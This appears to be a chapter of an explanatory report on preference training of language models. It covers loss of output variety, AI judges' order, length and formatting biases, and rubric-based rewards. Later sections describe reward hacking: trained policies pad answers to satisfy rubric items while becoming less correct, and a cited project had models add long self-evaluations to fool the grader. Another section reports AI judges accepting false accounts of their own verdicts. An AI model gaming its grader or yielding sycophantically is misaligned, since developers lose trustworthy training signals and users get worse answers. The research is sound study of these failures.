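| β = 1 | 1.5 | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| β = 0.25 | 3 | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| β = 0.1 | 6 | 95% | 4% | 0.4% |

The bias behind these numbers is mild, with 56% of raters choosing the first answer over the second and 61% choosing it over the third.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The reply that was more probable under a base model (one trained only to predict text) tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and a reply one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

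But these estimates can't go directly into the exponent, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text and the regression used the average per token. For a reply of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token is 0.0057 for the whole text, so the exponent at β = 0.25 is only 1.02, far from the 3 that would cube the probabilities. The odds ratio is easier to interpret. At β = 0.25, a ratio of 1.42 makes the more typical reply about four times as likely, relative to the other, as it was before training, which is a substantial effect.

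Two equally correct replies can also differ in clarity or relevance. The clearer one may well be more probable, so part of the estimated bias could be good judgement. The researchers checked four preference datasets with five base models and found that the preferred reply was more probable 54 to 62% of the time. They couldn't match those replies on correctness, and GPT-4 had labelled one of the datasets.

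### Variety before and after preference training

Robert Kirk, Ishita Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, and measured how much the summaries of the same post differed.

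After RLHF, the summaries were much more alike in wording and in meaning, as measured by a sentence-embedding model. A third measure, of how often the summaries contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which suggests that the model had learned a general style that it used across posts. Best-of-16 with the same reward model did not have this effect, so the reward model alone can't explain it.

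In return, the RLHF model wrote better summaries, as rated by GPT-4, both of Reddit posts and of news articles, which it hadn't trained on. The quality of both models' summaries fell by about the same amount on news, so on this task RLHF improved overall quality but didn't reduce the loss from changing the type of text. On a separate task, whose hardest test used instructions with several steps, the RLHF model's performance fell less than the other model's. Kirk and colleagues saw no clear difference in variety on that task, perhaps because their measures suit short texts.

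In the same study, a stronger KL penalty lowered both quality and variety, even though it should keep the policy closer to its varied starting point. This contradicts the formula, probably because the formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real training may not approach. A developer can't assume that raising β will restore variety.

Supervised fine-tuning may reduce variety more than preference training does. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems at each stage of training Tulu 3, a model with publicly available intermediate versions. On a scale where 100% means that the poems have nothing in common, the base model scored 45.4%. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 20.8%, and direct preference optimisation then reduced it to 10.8%. About 70% of the loss therefore came before preference training, although preference training roughly halved the variety that remained.

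Supervised fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can leave a model less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data. The effect of reinforcement learning also varies. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 99% of its variety when the reward was for following instructions and 88% when it was for code. Fully trained models were less varied than the base model on average over 15 tasks, but they were much better. Their win rates on two summarisation tests were 83 to 95%, against 26 to 48% for the base model, so some of the lost variety was probably bad writing.

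### Similar answers from different models

Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions taken from real conversations, and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. They measured similarity on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

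Unrelated answers are a poor baseline, because two answers to the same question share a topic and a format however different their ideas are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and between 20 and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But neither team collected human answers, so it is unknown whether 25 people would have given more varied ones.

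Schaeffer and colleagues found the metaphor "time is a river" in 80.5% of 750 new answers from 15 models, and in 90.2% of the answers they obtained from the original team. They object to the original description of two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", because the weaver appeared in only 3.3% of the original answers and many rarer metaphors made up the rest. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

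Preference training is only one possible reason that models resemble each other. Developers train on much the same web text, which contained the metaphor of time as a river long before chatbots existed. Some also train on text written by other companies' models, and may share data suppliers. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and synthetic text as possible causes but did not test any.

Shared data and typicality bias would also reinforce each other. Suppose two models both start with the probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% from the earlier example. They give the same answer

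0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38%

of the time. After each model's training has sharpened the split to 78%, 17% and 5%, they agree 64% of the time. The common data decides which answer they share, and the sharpening decides how often they give it. Comparing the base models of several companies with their finished chatbots would show how much each contributes.

### When narrowing does harm

When a question has one right answer, variety helps only if the model doesn't always find that answer. Ten independent attempts at a problem, each with a 10% chance of success, succeed at least once about 65% of the time, but ten copies of the same attempt succeed only 10% of the time. Best-of-N sampling also gains less when the outputs are similar, because it can only choose among the outputs the policy produces.

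Loss of variety in stories and ideas harms the group, even though someone who reads only one story has no reason to complain. For example, a teacher whose thirty pupils all consulted the same chatbot may get thirty versions of one plot. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which stories written with AI help were rated higher individually but resembled one another more.

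If a chatbot gives every user the same fair account of both sides of a dispute, its wording varies less but no one's view is hidden. If it always takes the same side when asked, the other view disappears from its answers, as minority preferences do when a reward model averages over raters.

### Prompting for variety

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, a user asks for five, each with its probability. This increases variety because the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a range of jokes rather than the single most typical joke.

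The new prompt raised measured variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Given the opening "Without a goodbye," one model had previously begun all three of its stories with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving a cold side of the bed. With the new prompt, it wrote about an email from a friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing in a club. People who rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) also found more variety with the new prompt.

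| | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for five at once. Asking for probabilities as well mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, adding probabilities to an otherwise similar request changed coverage by at most about seven percentage points, and sometimes reduced it. The basic version of the method also lowered writing quality somewhat, though less in larger models, and generating five answers takes more computation than generating one.

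Jiang and colleagues had less success with min-p sampling, which changes how the program picks each word. When they used it, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers should address the problem in training too, so that users don't have to. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one method's weak results are little evidence about other methods, and they found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. The two positions are compatible, because changing the prompt helps only the people who know to do it.

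### Training for variety

A developer can change which outputs the training favours. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method, DivPO, that selects rare but good replies as the preferred ones, and another that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first trains the model on additional creative writing, then uses reinforcement learning to reward varied stories.

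*Creative Priming* (2026) describes a reward that multiplies a reply's quality by its difference from other replies to the same prompt. A reply with zero quality gets no reward, however different it is. But a worse reply can still get a higher reward than a better one. For example, a reply with a quality of 4 and a difference of 0.6 gets 2.4, while one with a quality of 8 and a difference of 0.2 gets 1.6. If a model produces the difference score, the policy can also learn to raise it with unusual wording and no new idea. And a rare reply that gets a high reward becomes common, which defeats the purpose. *Creative Priming* tries to avoid this last problem by training the creative process without reinforcing particular replies.

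Subtracting the typicality bonus from the reward would be more direct. With the right α, the exponent would return to 1 and the three equally good answers would return to probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the estimate of α were too high, however, training would favour text just for being improbable, and most improbable text is bad.

Maximum variety is the wrong goal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* treats both too little and too much variety as errors, and reports that fine-tuning can move a model towards a target whichever error it starts with. For stories or opinions, the natural target is the range of answers that people give to the same prompt. To measure that range, a developer would have to collect many people's answers to each prompt, because comparisons between two of a model's own outputs don't show how much people's answers vary.

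## Replacing human judges with AI judges, written criteria or tests

Developers have replaced some human judgements with another AI system, a written list of criteria, or a test with a definite result, which can avoid some of the failures of human raters. People still decide what each of these should check for, so their mistakes can still affect training.

### Feedback from written principles

Training on AI feedback began with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which describes how researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it harmful requests, such as asking for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. They then told it to criticise its answer according to a written principle and rewrite the answer. After several rounds with randomly drawn principles, they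 fine-tuned the model on the final versions.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and an AI judge picked the one that better fitted a principle. These choices trained a reward model, and the rest of the process was ordinary RLHF. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues replaced tens of thousands of human labels with about ten principles. Ten sentences carry little information, so most of the AI judge's idea of harm has to come from its earlier training. But anyone can read ten principles and object to one of them, which isn't possible with tens of thousands of labels. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and that a wider group should redevelop them. If people disagree about a principle, the judge applies the view of whoever wrote it.

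The method made Anthropic's assistant less evasive. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the previous assistant sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of a conversation. The new assistant explained its objections, and crowdworkers preferred it to assistants trained on human harm labels. However, the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions. Such instructions could have helped the original raters too.

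Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also notes that people need substantial time and resources to review even a subset of a model's outputs. An AI judge doesn't tire or need protection from distressing material. But if one judge labels all the data, its biases affect every label.

### Order, length and the judge's own text

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges from nine providers. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge unaffected by order would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of an even split and Claude Opus 4.6 within 0.4. GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points, and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2.

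Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also among the most repeatable judges, though Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points. Repeating a comparison in the same order can expose an inconsistent judge, but not one that always chooses the first answer. Developers therefore often run the comparison again with the answers reversed and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between judges' verdicts and the difference in length between two answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this more directly with 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the right verdict was a tie. Its score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. It uses a similar score to compare formatted answers with the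 same content in plain prose.

| Judge | Correlation with length, ordinary answers | Preference for expanded answers | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, so a correlation near zero doesn't rule out a preference for padding. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

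On 30 of the formatting pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Two people are too few for a strong baseline, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' participants liked lists much more than these two did. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research in which rich formatting and fake references swayed AI judges as well as people, so replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove those biases.

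A judge that favours its own writing would be a problem for a developer who uses one model to both write and grade answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of combined text and images tended to score their own outputs higher. But *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge's own text may be better, so the judge shows bias only if it rates its text further ahead of other models' text than independent judges do. In Soumik's comparison of answers from Gemini and Claude, judges did not consistently favour answers from their own model family, so the evidence for this bias is weaker than the evidence for formatting bias.

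Reversing the order of the answers does not correct a judge's preference for long or formatted ones. Soumik combined reversal with a list of criteria and step-by-step reasoning, which raised agreement with human labels by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were small enough that they could be due to chance.

Agreement with people is also an incomplete test of an AI judge. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on two sets of comparisons, one labelled by human preference and the other by which answer was objectively correct. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges' agreement with the labels ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51 on the first set, but from 0.27 to 0.88 on the second. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth at matching preferences and twentieth at identifying correct answers.

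### Judges told they had chosen the other answer

Wu found that people seldom objected when he swapped their choices, and he ran a similar test on 15 AI judges. Each judge compared 200 pairs of replies and explained its choices. In the next message, Wu calmly told the judge that it had preferred the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine judges accepted the false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

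The AI judges had an advantage over the human participants because their choice and their reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had them first give only a letter, without reasons, acceptance of the false account rose significantly in four of the 15 judges. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its letter was still in the conversation and contradicted the false account. Six judges continued to correct nearly every false account.

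Most judges gave way when the message reported their choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that they should reconsider. The median judge did so 91.4% of the time. This median covers 13 judges because a coding error gave the other two a message that also misreported their choice.

A judge can reasonably change its verdict on a close pair, but the message gave it no reason to. In ordinary labelling, nobody argues with the judge after its verdict, so the 91.4% doesn't estimate how many AI labels are wrong. It does suggest that discussing verdicts with a judge is an unreliable way to check them. An output that praises itself might also influence the judge, though Wu didn't test this.

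### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric divides a judgement into items that a judge can check one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as

(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k·c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k),

where each c is 1 if the answer satisfies the item and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the item's weight. One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. With the weights they used in training, its rubric is roughly as follows.

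| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose should correct only part of the problem | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 |
| Explains what his base deficit, a measure of excess acid, indicates | 0.3 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too quickly | 0.9 |

An answer that satisfies every item except the dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 81%. An answer that gives only the correct formula and dose would be safer to follow, but it scores 2.0/5.3, or 38%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, in which a response can miss a critical item and make up the lost reward on easier ones. A developer can instead group items so that an answer gets credit for a group only if it satisfies every item in it.

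Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, using reference answers as a guide. A 7-billion-parameter model then wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring answers more probable.

The best version replaced the weighted sum with a single overall score from a judge that read the whole rubric. The model trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, than a model trained on a judge's overall score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which gives rubric-trained models an advantage, but the model also did up to 7% better on multiple-choice science questions.

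In a smaller test, rubrics written by people led to a HealthBench score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer. Rubrics that a model wrote without the reference answer led to 32.0%, barely above the 31.7% reached when a judge used no rubric and compared each answer with the reference. The knowledge in the reference answer therefore seems to matter about as much as the rubric.

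### Satisfying the items but not their purpose

A policy can exploit grading mistakes or gaps in the rubric. To separate the two, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained a model on medical and science questions and had three leading AI models regrade its answers using the same rubrics.

Three regraders rechecked items that the training grader had newly marked as satisfied since the last check. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both training graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit for half of a two-part item or for a claim the answer never made.

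Training with the stronger grader did not solve the problem. AI judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts, but judges without it preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics put too much weight on what an answer should include and too little on what it should avoid. About 90% of the weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving things out. It is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. The trained model's answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

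The judges without a rubric were AI models with their own biases, and no people compared the complete answers. Each setup also had only one training run. Still, all three judges agreed on the direction of the effect, and the growth in length can be measured without a judge's opinion. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite a project in which models added long evaluations of their own work to fool the grader.

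As with a learned reward model, the developer needs to know when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two narrows as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the regraders' scores peaked. The training reward peaked at or near the end of training, even when the regraders' scores had already begun to fall.

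Several remedies change the rubric or the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of items at each training step, so the policy can't keep optimising for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training begins. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) divides an answer into small units and measures precision, the share of units that are both necessary and correct. It rewards the harmonic mean of precision and the share of the rubric satisfied, which is low if either is low. With equal weights, an answer that satisfies 90% of the rubric with 40% precision scores 0.55, lower than the 0.75 for an answer that satisfies 70% with 80% precision.

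### Tests with a definite result

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer without a human or AI judge. It can compare the result with the known answer, verify a formal proof, or run a program against unit tests, which check its behaviour on particular inputs. This requires a checkable right answer, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes. A well-designed test doesn't reward length, confidence or flattery.

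But a test also rewards wrong work that passes it. If the reward depends only on the final answer to a mathematics problem, a solution that reaches the right number through invalid reasoning earns full reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research that added rubrics to penalise such reasoning. Unit tests can have a similar problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in a benchmark, the programs hardly became more correct.

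A proof checker doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended. If the writer leaves out a hard case by mistake, a valid proof of the easier statement still receives full reward. This error is easier to correct than a rater's taste, because once someone notices it, the writer can fix the statement for every future attempt.

### What people still do

Large developers often don't disclose how much human preference data they still use. OpenAI's account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that in 2025 the company still used such data in training and in deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't give the amount.

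Two groups at the data company Scale AI, Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues, use methods that need no new preference comparisons for the reward. But people still supply expert knowledge and check the judges. Clinicians wrote roughly 48,000 criteria for HealthBench. Gunjal and colleagues found that AI judges given a rubric more often scored answers approved by medical practitioners above deliberately altered versions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their three regraders agreed with medical and science experts about as well as people agree with one another on similar tests.

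Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the problems of preference data could fade as developers rely more on checkable answers, AI-generated data and training in reasoning. But they argue that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They also argue that the problems extend to constitutional principles and AI judges, because using these also means treating human judgements as a stable standard.

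The first view is most convincing for mathematics and programming, where a good test can replace the rater's opinion. The evidence on medical advice fits the second view better. No rater in Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs rewarded length, but the answers still grew longer because the rubrics mostly listed things to include.

Faults in written criteria are easier to find than a bias spread across thousands of choices. Mahmoud and colleagues found the imbalance by sorting the rubric items by type. A developer could then change the weights without collecting new labels, but would probably have to ask people to compare answers to find out whether the new ones were better.
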